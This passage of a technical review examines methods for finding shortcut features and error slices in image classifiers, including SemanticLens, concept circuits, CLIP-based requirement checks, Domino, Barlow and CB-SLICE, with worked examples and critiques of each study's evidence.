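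Here $s$ is cosine similarity, $V_{\text{valid}}$ and $V_{\text{spur}}$ are the embedded lists, and $\vartheta_0$ is the embedding of an empty phrase. Subtracting the second term removes the neuron's baseline similarity to any text.

Four invented neurons show the possible outcomes for the class "ox", with "curved horns" as the only valid concept and "palm tree" as the only spurious one:

| Neuron | Similarity to "curved horns" | Similarity to "palm tree" | Similarity to empty phrase | Valid score | Spurious score | Result |
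|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.02 | valid |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.08 | spurious |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 | both |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.22 | −0.06 | −0.04 | unexpected |

Neuron 4 resembles nothing on either list, so a person has to look at its crops. The number of neurons that match neither list depends on the lists themselves. Each score is a maximum, so adding a phrase cannot lower it, and with enough phrases almost every neuron will match something.

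The relevance weighting is necessary because a network with a thousand classes may need to represent palm trees for some of them, and the concern is whether it uses them to recognize oxen. Dreyer and colleagues score each neuron by its highest relevance on any test image of the class, so a neuron that mattered a great deal for one photograph and not at all for the others still counts as important.

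### The ox audit

Dreyer and colleagues applied SemanticLens to ResNet50v2, labelling its neurons with phrases one might associate with oxen, such as "horns", "hooves" and "plowing". Some neurons with high relevance for "ox" matched none of these phrases better than an empty one. The crops for these neurons showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which accompany oxen in the dataset. The neuron for Indian people was also relevant to "butcher shop" and "rickshaw", and the one for watermarks to "safe", the class in which Achtibat and colleagues had earlier found a watermark.

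In the preprint, the neuron for Indian people and a neuron for long-furred animals on grass are in the same layer and have the same number, 179. Either one of the numbers is a misprint, or a single neuron responds to both and neither label is adequate.

For the audit, the researchers listed valid concepts, such as a wide muzzle and a large muscular body, and spurious ones, which included the discoveries and others such as "cart" and "savanna". Some of the relevant neurons matched curved horns or short, rough fur, while others matched palm trees, carts and Indian people.

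To test how much these spurious concepts affect the network, the researchers used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce pictures of the concepts without an ox. They compared the network's "ox" scores on these pictures with its scores on real ox photographs using the AUC, which here is the probability that a random ox photograph scores higher than a random generated picture. For pictures with only one of the three concepts, the AUC was above 0.98. For pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, it fell to 0.91, so the picture without an ox scored higher in about 9 of 100 comparisons. For more than half of these pictures, "ox" was among the network's five highest-scoring classes out of a thousand.

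Being in the top five is not the same as being the prediction. Like the watermark on the safe, a concept can add to a score without deciding which class comes first. Suppose that a clearly visible ox contributes 6 points to the "ox" score, a half-hidden one 3, palm trees 1, and a cart and an Indian person 1.5 each, while the best rival class always scores 5:

| Picture | Points from the animal | Points from the surroundings | "Ox" score | Outcome |
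|---|---|---|---|---|
| palm trees only | 0 | 1 | 1 | correctly not "ox" |
| person, cart and palm trees | 0 | 4 | 4 | correctly not "ox", but close |
| clear ox in a bare field | 6 | 0 | 6 | correctly "ox" |
| half-hidden ox with person, cart and palm trees | 3 | 4 | 7 | correctly "ox" |
| half-hidden ox in a bare field | 3 | 0 | 3 | missed |

This network uses the surroundings in three of the five pictures, but its only error is on a picture that lacks them. The generated pictures, which correspond to the first two rows, show how the network responds to the spurious concepts when there is no ox. The failure to worry about is that the network misses an ox when those concepts are absent. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested both cases by removing the tag from horse photographs and pasting it onto a picture of a car.

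A comparison with a second network is better evidence that the audit identified something real. VGG16 had relevant neurons for carts and savanna but, unlike ResNet50v2, none for palm trees. With a savanna behind the person and cart, the AUC was below 0.9 for both networks. When palm trees replaced the savanna, ResNet50v2 reacted much more strongly than VGG16, as expected from the neurons' labels. One would still want to check the pictures for animals, because the generator may itself associate carts with oxen and have drawn an animal into some of them.

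### Twenty-six more classes and a skin cancer model

Dreyer and colleagues then audited 26 other ImageNet classes, using only lists of valid concepts. Every class had at least one relevant neuron that did not match its list. For example, the network used snow as evidence for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and an African American person for "steel drum".

Every class failed, but the standard is strict, since one relevant neuron that matches none of the valid concepts is enough to fail a class. The lists of valid concepts are also debatable. The list for "red fox" includes "running through snow" and "camouflaged in grass", and the list for "pier" includes "open water view". A neuron for snow is therefore acceptable for foxes but counts as a fault for shovels. A neuron may also match nothing because it responds to several unrelated things or to something abstract like a silvery texture.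 Dreyer and colleagues found many such neurons in VGG16, whose alignment was low, so a low score can reflect neurons that are hard to describe as well as neurons that respond to the wrong things. They describe the test with generated pictures only for the ox, and without that test we can't tell how many of the 26 classes have a failure mode.

In medicine, an expert can justify the lists. The researchers trained a VGG16 network to distinguish melanoma from other skin conditions in ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images. They took their valid concepts from the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to check a mark's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. The spurious list contained hairs, rulers, plasters, reddened skin and pen marks. The researchers made the comparison using a version of CLIP trained on skin images.

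The network had learned some of the medical signs, including the blue-white veil that can indicate melanoma. But neurons for red skin and blue plasters had high relevance for "other", and neurons for rulers were slightly more relevant to "melanoma". An ordinary test would probably have missed the problem with red skin and plasters, because no melanoma image in the test set contained either, so both reliably predicted "other".

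Dreyer and colleagues tried switching off 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer and, as a separate repair, retraining the network after removing the images with these artefacts and pasting artificial ones onto other images at random. Both repairs improved accuracy on test images without artefacts, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. When the researchers added artefacts to clean test images, only retraining greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to them. The network with the neurons switched off remained highly sensitive, and a red tint still lowered its accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%.

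So the audit found neurons that represented the artefacts, but evidently missed other parts of the network that responded to them. The result for the red tint is also odd. If red skin counts as evidence for "other", reddening a non-melanoma image should make the correct answer more likely. Perhaps the network does not treat a uniform tint as reddened skin, in which case this test measures sensitivity to something else.

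### Reading links between concepts from the weights

With SemanticLens, a person still has to decide which concepts are spurious. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) try to automate that decision for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches. In each layer, an attention step exchanges information between patches, and a small network called an MLP then processes each patch separately.

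Chen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the MLPs:

$$z^l = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}^l\, x^l), \qquad \hat y^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, z^{l'}.$$

The encoder turns the MLP's input $x^l$ in layer $l$ into a list of features $z^l$, and $\phi$ keeps most of them at zero. The decoders approximate the MLP's output by adding up contributions from the features of this layer and all earlier ones. Once training is over, the matrices are fixed, so an auditor can read from them how strongly feature $s$ feeds a later feature $t$ without running any images:

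$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle .$$

The sum contains everything that $s$ writes into the layers between the two features, and the inner product measures how well the sum matches the pattern that activates $t$. But many pairs have a large weight even though they are hardly ever active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the share of cases in which both features are active. A weight of 0.9 between features that are active together 2% of the time becomes 0.018, while a weight of 0.2 between features that are active together 50% of the time becomes 0.10. They call the resulting graph a global concept circuit.

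To test it, they took 50 ImageNet classes, replaced the ten most strongly linked features for each class with their average values, and measured the accuracy:

| Model | Intact | Ten by weight and joint activity | Ten by weight alone | Ten by joint activity alone | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

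The combined measure found the most important features in all three models. The result was clearest in CLIP, where removing these features caused a 38-point drop, while removing random features caused a 6-point rise.

The search for shortcuts uses the same two quantities. For each class, Chen and colleagues choose a feature with a strong influence on the class score and examine the concepts that feed into it. They measure joint activity on images of the class from three datasets to avoid inheriting the bias of any one. They classify a concept as causal if it has a strong link to the feature and often occurs with the class, common if it often occurs but has a weak link, and spurious if it has a strong link but rarely occurs. In the transformer trained on ImageNet labels, this rule flagged graffiti as spurious for "freight car" and bird feeders as spurious for "hummingbird". Both results agree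 with earlier findings by other researchers.

The rule will miss many of the shortcuts described so far. If 95% of the waterbirds in every available dataset are on water, water is strongly linked to the class and often present, so the rule counts it as causal. The rule can find a cue that the model weighs more heavily than its frequency justifies. But it looks for strong links among features that are rarely active together, where Chen and colleagues found weights to be least trustworthy. Each candidate therefore needs its own test, such as removing the graffiti feature and checking the score for "freight car". Two example classes are too few to estimate how many of the flagged concepts would be false alarms.

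Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to interpret the features, that the transcoder captures attention only indirectly, and that the global graph does not fully capture causal relations.

They also report repairing a classifier built on CLIP, using graphs computed from individual images. They compared the features active on Waterbirds training images with water and with land backgrounds, and neutralised those that appeared in only one of the two sets. The classifier's accuracy rose from 48% to 71% for waterbirds on land and fell from 98% to 95% for landbirds on land. Neutralising the same number of random active features lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land to 22%, so the choice of features mattered. But this procedure requires images already sorted by background, so it doesn't test the automatic search.

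### Checking a model against written requirements

An auditor can also write down what a model ought to notice and measure how often it does. For a photograph of a truck, the network's activations should be closer to "wheels" than to "tail". Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, check conditions like this one by translating a network's activations into CLIP's space. They learn a matrix $M$ and a vector $d$ that minimise the average of

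$$\lVert M f(x) + d - g(x) \rVert^2$$

over the training images, where $f(x)$ stands for the activations before the network's last layer and $g(x)$ for CLIP's own embedding of the image. The requirement "wheels > tail" holds for an image if $M f(x) + d$ has a higher cosine similarity to the text "wheels" than to the text "tail".

The test case was a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into ten classes, with 18 attributes as concepts. Six attributes are relevant to trucks and twelve are not, so pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives $6 \times 12 = 72$ requirements. When the network classified a truck correctly, most of these requirements usually held. Exceptions were "metallic > tail" and several that involved text, such as the lettering on a truck.

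The same translation helps to locate an error. If CLIP's classifier gets the image right from its own embedding but wrong from the translated activations, the error is probably in the layers that produced those activations, which Hu and colleagues call the encoder. If it gets both right, the activations were good enough and the error is probably in the network's last layer. One ship that the network classified as a dog still came out as "ship" after translation, so the error was in the last layer. Another came out as "frog", which points to the encoder.

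The network got 163 of the 5,000 test images wrong. CLIP classified 145 of these correctly, and Hu and colleagues attributed the network's errors on 61 of them to the encoder and on the other 84 to the last layer. To check the attribution, they damaged the network. When they randomly changed a few neurons in every convolutional layer of the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the last layer. When they changed the last layer instead, it attributed 4,571 errors to that layer and 101 to the encoder. But when they damaged only one block of the encoder, it wrongly attributed 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the last layer.

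Requirements such as "wheels > wings" and "text > horns" held much less often for trucks with encoder errors than for correctly classified trucks, with rates 0.25 to 0.45 lower. Hu and colleagues infer that the network has trouble with images that contain wheels or text. But only eight trucks had encoder errors, so two photographs are enough to shift a rate by 0.25. More trucks are needed to test this inference.

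They also propose using the requirements to warn of errors while the model is in use. The system would check whether a new image's pattern of satisfied requirements looks more like earlier correct predictions or earlier errors. The reported results are hard to interpret because detection rates for individual classes range from 50% to 100%, but the total is 16.3%, which can't be an average of the same results. For horses and similar animals, the system raised a false alarm on about 92% of the correct predictions.

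### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

The requirements in that study all came from someone who knew what a truck looks like. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They used hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. In the training images of a single class, they planted either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

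They confirmed that a model had learned the signal by adding it to images that the model had not assigned to class $j$, the class with the planted signal:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{prediction with the signal} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction without it} \neq j\big).$$

A score above 0.85 made it a shortcut model. If the score was below 0.1 for every signal and class, it was a normal model. Knowing which was which, the researchers could compare the explanations in three ways:

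| Measure | What they compared | What high similarity means |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | the shortcut model's explanation of an image with the signal, and an ideal one that highlights only the signal | the method reveals the signal |
| Cause for concern | the shortcut model's and the normal model's explanations of images without the signal | the user has no reason to become suspicious |
| False alarm | the normal model's and the shortcut model's explanations of images with the signal | the user may blame a sound model |

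They tested heatmaps, TCAV, and a method that lists the training images with the most influence on a prediction. Heatmaps and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew to look for them, but were less effective at detecting the blur. When the researchers did not know the signal in advance, none of the methods detected it conclusively. Heatmaps also tended to highlight a tag that the model did not use.

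In a study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, saw predictions for dog photographs with one of three kinds of explanation or none. They rated how likely they would be to recommend the model for use. Only some were warned about possible shortcuts. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants identify the shortcut models, and only TCAV helped those who were warned, but only when the shortcut was a visible signal.

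*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown. Its title claims only that some explanations "may be effective". Even if the explanations of a sound and a faulty model differ measurably, a user who has only one of the two models cannot compare them.

SemanticLens removes one of the obstacles that Adebayo and colleagues identified. A heatmap of an untagged X-ray reveals nothing about the tag, as with the untagged horse photograph, but SemanticLens searches the whole dataset for the images that activate a neuron most. If the network has a neuron for tags and a few dozen of 50,000 images contain a tag, the search will find those images. This kind of search revealed the neurons for palm trees and Indian people, although nobody had put these concepts on the first list.

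Someone still has to recognise what the crops have in common. If a neuron responds to blurred backgrounds, its crops might show thirty different dogs, each in front of a blurred background, and a viewer could easily label the neuron "dog". Adebayo and colleagues' methods also had the most trouble with the blur signal.

A neuron can also go uninspected because it matches a valid concept. In the melanoma audit, the valid list included "blue color" because it can indicate melanoma, and the spurious list included blue plasters because earlier studies had reported them. An auditor who didn't know about the plasters would have left them off the list, and the plaster neuron might then have matched "blue color", so nobody would have looked at its crops.

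The ImageNet examples don't show how well the search works for people who don't already know what to look for. Achtibat and Dreyer had already published the watermark on the safe together, so the researchers knew what watermark neurons look like. For a fair test, researchers could plant a tag or a blur as Adebayo and colleagues did, run SemanticLens on the shortcut model and on a normal one, and give both lists of neurons to people who don't know which model each list came from. The normal model would also show how many neurons look suspicious when nothing is wrong, a count the 26-class audit lacks.

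### Faults inherited from CLIP

SemanticLens and the requirement checks both rely on CLIP's judgement, so CLIP's mistakes carry over into their results. Dreyer and colleagues tested their neuron labels by generating 40 pictures for each possible label and measuring how strongly the pictures activated the neuron. A label scores 1 if its pictures activate the neuron more than those of any other label, and 0 if they activate it least. For the last layer of ResNet50v2, labels chosen from ImageNet's class names averaged 0.75, compared with 0.06 for random labels. With a larger vocabulary that included colours, textures and parts, the average was 0.45. Many of the cues an auditor looks for, such as a striped background or a red tint, are textures or colours like those in the larger vocabulary.

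The choice of CLIP model also matters. With the same settings, the average score over five networks and three vocabularies was 0.54, 0.52 and 0.49 for three versions of CLIP. An auditor can repeat the labelling with another version and examine the neurons whose labels change. But agreement between versions is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may have learned the same associations from similar collections of captioned images. The generated pictures aren't an independent check either, because they come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which processes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder.

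The most serious case is a shortcut that both models share. Hu and colleagues had to leave out 18 of the 163 errors, and 6 of 28 for trucks, because CLIP had also misclassified those images. Both models may rely on the same misleading cue in these images, and the method cannot help with them. CLIP is susceptible to background cues. Chen and colleagues started from a classifier that used CLIP's embeddings and recognised only 48% of the waterbirds on land. Its final layer had learned from the skewed training set, but it could use the background only because the embeddings contained it.

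If CLIP associates carts with oxen, it may place a neuron for carts close to a phrase such as "large muscular body". The neuron then counts as valid, and the auditor never looks at its crops, which would clearly show the mistake. An auditor can reduce this risk by also checking the crops of the most relevant "valid" neurons. This is quick in ResNet50v2, where a few neurons dominate and one reaches 60.8% of the relevance for an ox image. It takes longer in VGG16, where no neuron exceeds 8.0% and there are many more crops to check.

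## How are separate errors grouped into one failure mode?

Searching a network's neurons produces a list of suspicious cues, some of which may never cause a mistake. An auditor can also start from the mistakes, which are easy to collect. But a developer can't do much about them without knowing which ones belong together and what they have in common.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of networks that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays partly by the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat the condition. These networks often miss a collapsed lung when there is no drain, and untreated patients most need the diagnosis. Any single missed X-ray may look like an ordinary hard case. Once someone recognises the group "collapsed lung, no drain", the hospital can measure the network's error rate on it, collect more such X-rays, or have a doctor check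 them.

A wrong description can lead developers to work on the wrong problem. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a company that believes its detector misses stop signs in snow. The company may send cars to collect photographs in snowy regions, or delay its launch there. If snow makes no difference, the effort is wasted, and retraining on the new photographs may even make the detector worse elsewhere.

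Slice discovery searches for such groups, called error slices. A useful slice has a high error rate and is coherent, meaning that one description fits its members. Both criteria are needed because a random handful of errors has an error rate of 100% but usually no common description, and a set of similar images may contain hardly any errors.

### Heatmaps, activations and CLIP

Most grouping algorithms put two images together if they are close in some space, so the groups depend on the space. SpRAy, short for spectral relevance analysis, compares heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in their study of the horse photographs. It has four steps:

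1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to those most similar to it, and split the resulting web into groups with many links inside and few between them (spectral clustering).
4. Look at the images in each group and decide what the model was using.

For the horse class, SpRAy produced four groups. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another it relied on hurdles and other surroundings. In the remaining two it relied on the copyright tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so the same cue in a different place can end up in a different group. This matters little for a tag that is always in a corner, but a cue that moves around, such as a dog's collar, could be split across several groups.

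SpRAy groups explanations of a model's predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. The model classified the tagged horse images correctly, so a search limited to errors would have missed them. Later researchers also used SpRAy's groups to choose images for repairing models.

GEORGE, which Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind*, clusters the network's activations separately within each class. It relies on the fact that kinds of image without their own labels often form separate clusters in the activations. The method uses these clusters directly in training that concentrates on the group with the worst results, so nobody has to name them. Sohoni and colleagues report gains of up to 22 percentage points in accuracy on the worst subclass. A developer who wants to photograph more examples of a group would still need a description of it.

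Spotlight, from *The Spotlight* (d'Eon and colleagues, 2021), searches the activations for dense regions where the network gives the correct labels low probabilities. It doesn't name the groups it finds. According to Johnson and colleagues, its inventors wrote the descriptions themselves after looking at the most typical images.

Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, embeds photographs with CLIP and medical data with similar image-and-text models. It then fits a mixture model, which describes the data as overlapping clusters and gives each image a probability of belonging to each one. The fit uses each image's embedding, its true label and the network's prediction, so images in the same cluster tend to look alike and share the same kind of mistake.

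Domino also uses CLIP to name each slice. It subtracts the average position of the class from the average position of the slice, and chooses the phrase that best matches the difference. Suppose that waterbirds average $(0.8, 0.1)$ and the slice averages $(0.8, 0.4)$, while the phrase "a waterbird" is at $(1, 0)$ and "a bird in a forest" is at $(0.2, 0.9)$. The dot product of the slice's average with each phrase is 0.80 for "a waterbird" and 0.52 for "a bird in a forest", so without the subtraction Domino would choose the phrase that describes the whole class. The difference is $(0, 0.3)$, and its dot products with the two phrases are 0 and 0.27, so Domino chooses "a bird in a forest".

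To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings with a known slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The settings covered three causes of failure: the slice was rare in the training data, lacked a feature that usually accompanies the label, or contained many wrong labels. Some settings used simulated predictions because a real network may have other weaknesses, and a method would get no credit for finding them. Domino identified the known slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%.

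### Rules that predict an error

Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, look for simple rules that predict when a network will be wrong. Their tool, Barlow, works as follows:

1. Run all images of a class through a second, robust network, which its developers have trained to resist small adversarial changes. The activations before its output layer serve as features, because people find them easier to interpret than those of an ordinary network.
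2. Keep the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the inspected network was right.
3. Fit a decision tree to predict the errors. At each branch, the tree asks whether one feature is above or below a threshold, and it has at most three levels.
4. Show a person the images in which the chosen feature is strongest, heatmaps of the feature, and altered images that exaggerate it.

An ordinary ResNet50 misclassified 30.9% of photographs of purses. The best single question was about a feature that seemed to represent a buckle. The error rate was 41.8% on photographs where this feature was weak, and these photographs accounted for 64.1% of all errors on purses. These figures imply an error rate of 21.0% on the other purses, about half as high.

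Singla and colleagues score a tree by averaging the error rates of its branches' end points, each weighted by its share of all the errors:

$$0.418 \times 0.641 + 0.210 \times 0.359 = 0.343.$$

The original error rate was 0.309, so the tree adds only 0.034. Other features separated the errors better. The error rate for monasteries rose from 38.6% to 63.5% in images without greenery. For pigs, it rose from 33.2% to 68.4% when the feature for a pinkish animal was weak, and those images accounted for 78.4% of the errors.

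Greenery is a shortcut for recognising monasteries, but a buckle is part of many purses. Singla and colleagues call a feature like the buckle overemphasised because the network relies on it too much and neglects other parts of the object. A person has to decide whether a feature is a shortcut or overemphasised, and the choice affects the repair. Singla and colleagues suggest adding photographs of monasteries with varied backgrounds, and covering some of the buckles in the training images of purses.

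The rules describe correlations, and purses without buckles may also differ in shape or size. When the inspected network is an ordinary one, the features come from the other network, so the inspected network may not represent buckles at all. The reported increases in error rate are probably somewhat too large, because the tree selects the best of 20 features on the same images used to calculate the error rates.

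In a crowd study with 312 workers and 1,200 feature visualisations, the average ratings for ease of description and confidence were above the middle of the scale for more than 800 features. But workers who find a feature easy to describe may still describe it differently. Workers described one feature rated as easy as "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face".

Singla and colleagues also gave Barlow to 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft for an hour each. Each participant examined two classes, the first from a set whose features the crowd workers had found easy. All 14 could describe the features for at least one class, and 10 could for both. One noticed that a feature used for seat belts looked like a hair detector. Another suspected that the model only recognised water jugs in professional photographs or against clean backgrounds. Participants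 most often proposed collecting more data. They found the tool useful, but Johnson and colleagues point out that nobody checked whether their explanations were correct.

### Grouping by mispredicted concepts

Domino takes its names from CLIP and Barlow takes its features from a second network, so either may describe an error in terms that the failing network doesn't use. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) avoids this by analyzing a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the label only from its own concept predictions. The method takes the misclassified validation images, selects the concepts that most affect the output, groups the images by the model's predictions for those concepts, and names each group after the concepts that determine its membership.

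For the first step, it intervenes on each concept, setting it once to 0 and once to 1, and measures how far the class probabilities move. Let $\hat c_i$ be the predicted probability of concept $i$, $\hat y$ the original class probabilities, and $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ and $\hat y_{c_i=1}$ the probabilities after the two interventions. The concept's score for one image is

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D(\hat y_{c_i=0} \,\|\, \hat y) + \hat c_i\, D(\hat y_{c_i=1} \,\|\, \hat y), \qquad D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_l p_l \ln \frac{p_l}{q_l}.$$

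$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ. Suppose that the network gives "medium size" a probability of 0.9 and its output for landbird and waterbird is $(0.6, 0.4)$. With the concept set to 0, the output is $(0.2, 0.8)$, and with it set to 1, $(0.65, 0.35)$. Then

$$D(\hat y_{c_i=0} \,\|\, \hat y) = 0.2 \ln \tfrac{0.2}{0.6} + 0.8 \ln \tfrac{0.8}{0.4} = 0.335,$$

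$$D(\hat y_{c_i=1} \,\|\, \hat y) = 0.65 \ln \tfrac{0.65}{0.6} + 0.35 \ln \tfrac{0.35}{0.4} = 0.005,$$

$$T_i = 0.1 \times 0.335 + 0.9 \times 0.005 \approx 0.038.$$

The method averages these scores over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the top ten concepts per class.

The weights are reasonable if the predicted probabilities are reliable. But suppose the bird is not medium-sized, so the network is confidently wrong. Correcting the concept to 0 changes the output by 0.335, but the score includes only a tenth of that change. At a probability of 0.99, it would include only a hundredth. If another concept has a probability of 0.5 and either intervention on it changes the output by 0.05, it scores 0.05 and ranks above the confident mistake.

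The score can therefore be too low for concepts that the model predicts confidently but wrongly. The problem is worse in the models of Konforti and colleagues, who train the label predictor on concepts rounded to 0 or 1. If the predictor also receives rounded values during scoring, then for a concept with a probability of 0.9, setting it to 1 changes nothing, and the score is 0.1 times the effect of setting it to 0. Since the validation images have concept labels, one could instead measure the effect of setting each concept to its true value, which would give 0.335 in the example.

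It is unclear how much this matters in practice. A concept only has to reach the top ten, and on Waterbirds the selected concepts gave better slices than the full set. But that experiment did not compare the score with one based on the true values.

In the second step, the method groups the errors into slices with a mixture model, as Domino does, but in the space of the selected concepts. It first converts each probability $p$ into its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 2.2 and 0.99 into 4.6, so predictions of 0.9 and 0.99 are farther apart. Two extra terms in the training loss favor slices whose members share both their true concepts and their predicted ones. One slice might then consist of small birds that the network predicts to be medium-sized.

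To name a slice, the method again sets each concept to 0 and to 1, this time measuring how much an image's probability of belonging to the slice changes. If removing "medium size" lowers that probability from 90% to 20%, the concept is a good candidate for the name. The paper's examples list five concepts for each slice and show whether the network predicted each as present or absent, and whether that prediction was right.

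Konforti and colleagues also rank the slices to help an auditor decide which to examine first. A slice ranks high if its members receive the same wrong label and lie close together. The ranking penalizes very small slices.

### Does CB-SLICE find the known groups?

Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known weak groups, using two measures. Precision@10 is the share of the ten most typical images in a slice that belong to the known group. Matched group frequency is the share of all images in the slice that belong to it. Both measures are calculated on the slice that best matches each known group, then averaged over the groups. For example, if 12 of a slice's 40 images show waterbirds on land, including nine of the ten most typical images, the slice has a Precision@10 of 0.9 and a matched group frequency of 0.3 for that group.

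The table shows the results for jointly trained bottleneck models. MetaShift contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, the network adds two digits from 0 to 3. Most pairs of ones are red, and pairs of twos are rare.

| Dataset | Known weak groups | Precision@10, CB-SLICE | Precision@10, Domino | Matched frequency, CB-SLICE | Matched frequency, Domino |
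|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbirds on water, waterbirds on land | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | blond men, women with heavy makeup | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| MetaShift | cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| MNIST-Sum | two ones not in red, two twos | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

GEORGE's Precision@10 was 0.18 on Waterbirds but 0.84 on MetaShift, and Spotlight's never exceeded 0.13. With sequentially trained models, CB-SLICE again did best, except on MetaShift, where it tied with GEORGE. Konforti and colleagues gave the Waterbirds validation set the same skew as the training set to keep the test realistic.

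The second CelebA group, women with heavy makeup, is unlikely to be a weak one. The network's task is to tell men from women, and it correctly classifies about 98% of the women who wear lipstick but only 71% of those who don't. The paper may have reversed the group's description.

CB-SLICE has an advantage because it groups only errors. On Waterbirds, the reported group sizes and accuracies imply that the jointly trained model makes about 95 errors on 3,696 validation images. About 30 of these errors are landbirds on water and 16 are waterbirds on land. In a random sample of ten errors, about 32% would therefore be landbirds on water and 17% waterbirds on land, an average of 0.24. In a random sample of ten images from the whole validation set, the shares would be about 4% and 1%. Konforti and colleagues also think their method probably leads because it is restricted to errors. CB-SLICE's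 score of 0.83 is far above 0.24, but GEORGE's 0.18 is below it, so the comparison partly measures whether a method sets aside the correct predictions first. It would have been useful to also test a simple clustering method on only the errors.

A method that forms more slices also has more chances of a good match. On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE formed ten slices and Domino formed four. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that matched frequency can favour many small slices, but they consider this acceptable because a small slice may isolate a more specific problem.

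The concept lists also included the shortcuts, which were the backgrounds for Waterbirds, "red" for MNIST-Sum, and "indoor" and "outdoor" for MetaShift. The results therefore show that the method can pick the right concept from a list, but not what happens when the shortcut is missing from it. Having the right concepts available isn't enough by itself, since HiBug2, which searches combinations of up to three concepts for low accuracy, received the same true concept labels and reached only 0.25 on Waterbirds.

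### Wrong concepts and rare combinations

In some slices, the network gets the concepts wrong. One slice contains landbirds on water that the model wrongly predicts to be medium-sized. About 94% of the dataset's images labelled "medium size" show waterbirds, as do nearly all of those that also have a lake in the background. The background alone doesn't explain these errors, because the model classifies about 80% of the landbirds on water correctly. In MNIST-Sum, one slice contains pairs in which the network classifies the right-hand 3 as a 2 and predicts a sum of 5 instead of 6. For this slice, Konforti and colleagues suggest adding training images that help distinguish the two digits.

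In other slices, the network predicts every concept in the name correctly but still gets the label wrong. For example, it recognises both digits in a pair of twos but gives the sum as 5. Only 25 of the 3,775 training images show this pair. The network makes the same kind of error on pairs of ones that are not red, which also have 25 training images. The jointly trained model misclassified every validation image in these two groups, while its accuracy on all other pairs was above 95%. A label predictor that had learned to add would handle a rare pair like any other, so this one has apparently learned which digits go with which sum. Blond men without a big nose are a similar case. About 1.5% of the men in CelebA have this combination of features, compared with about 22% of the women.

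These cases limit the paper's premise that systematic errors in a bottleneck model must originate in the concept predictions. Every label depends on those predictions, but the fault can also be in the part of the model that turns them into a label. The concept predictions are then already correct, so fixing the errors requires more examples of the rare combination or a better label predictor.

An auditor can look for the source of a bottleneck model's error by replacing all the predicted concepts with their true values. If the label becomes correct, the concept predictions caused the error. If it stays wrong, either the label predictor is at fault or the concept list lacks something that determines the label. Hu and colleagues compared encoder and last-layer errors for a similar purpose, but the test on a bottleneck model is more direct because it doesn't require a translation into CLIP's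 space.

Konforti and colleagues found some slices that match no known group, including the misread 3, but judged them only by looking at examples. For a slice of misclassified women, the concepts from CB-SLICE were clearly more useful than the rival methods' explanations, "native" and "man". But a few well-chosen examples can't show how often a new slice is a genuine failure mode.

The method also needs a bottleneck model and concept labels complete and accurate enough to describe the failures. A team with an ordinary network would have to train a second model, whose errors may differ. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network correctly classified 75.0% of the waterbirds on land, compared with 63.6% for the jointly trained bottleneck model and 47.7% for the sequentially trained one. A slice found in a bottleneck model may therefore reveal a weakness in the dataset but be less serious in the network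 the team uses.

### Do people describe the groups correctly?

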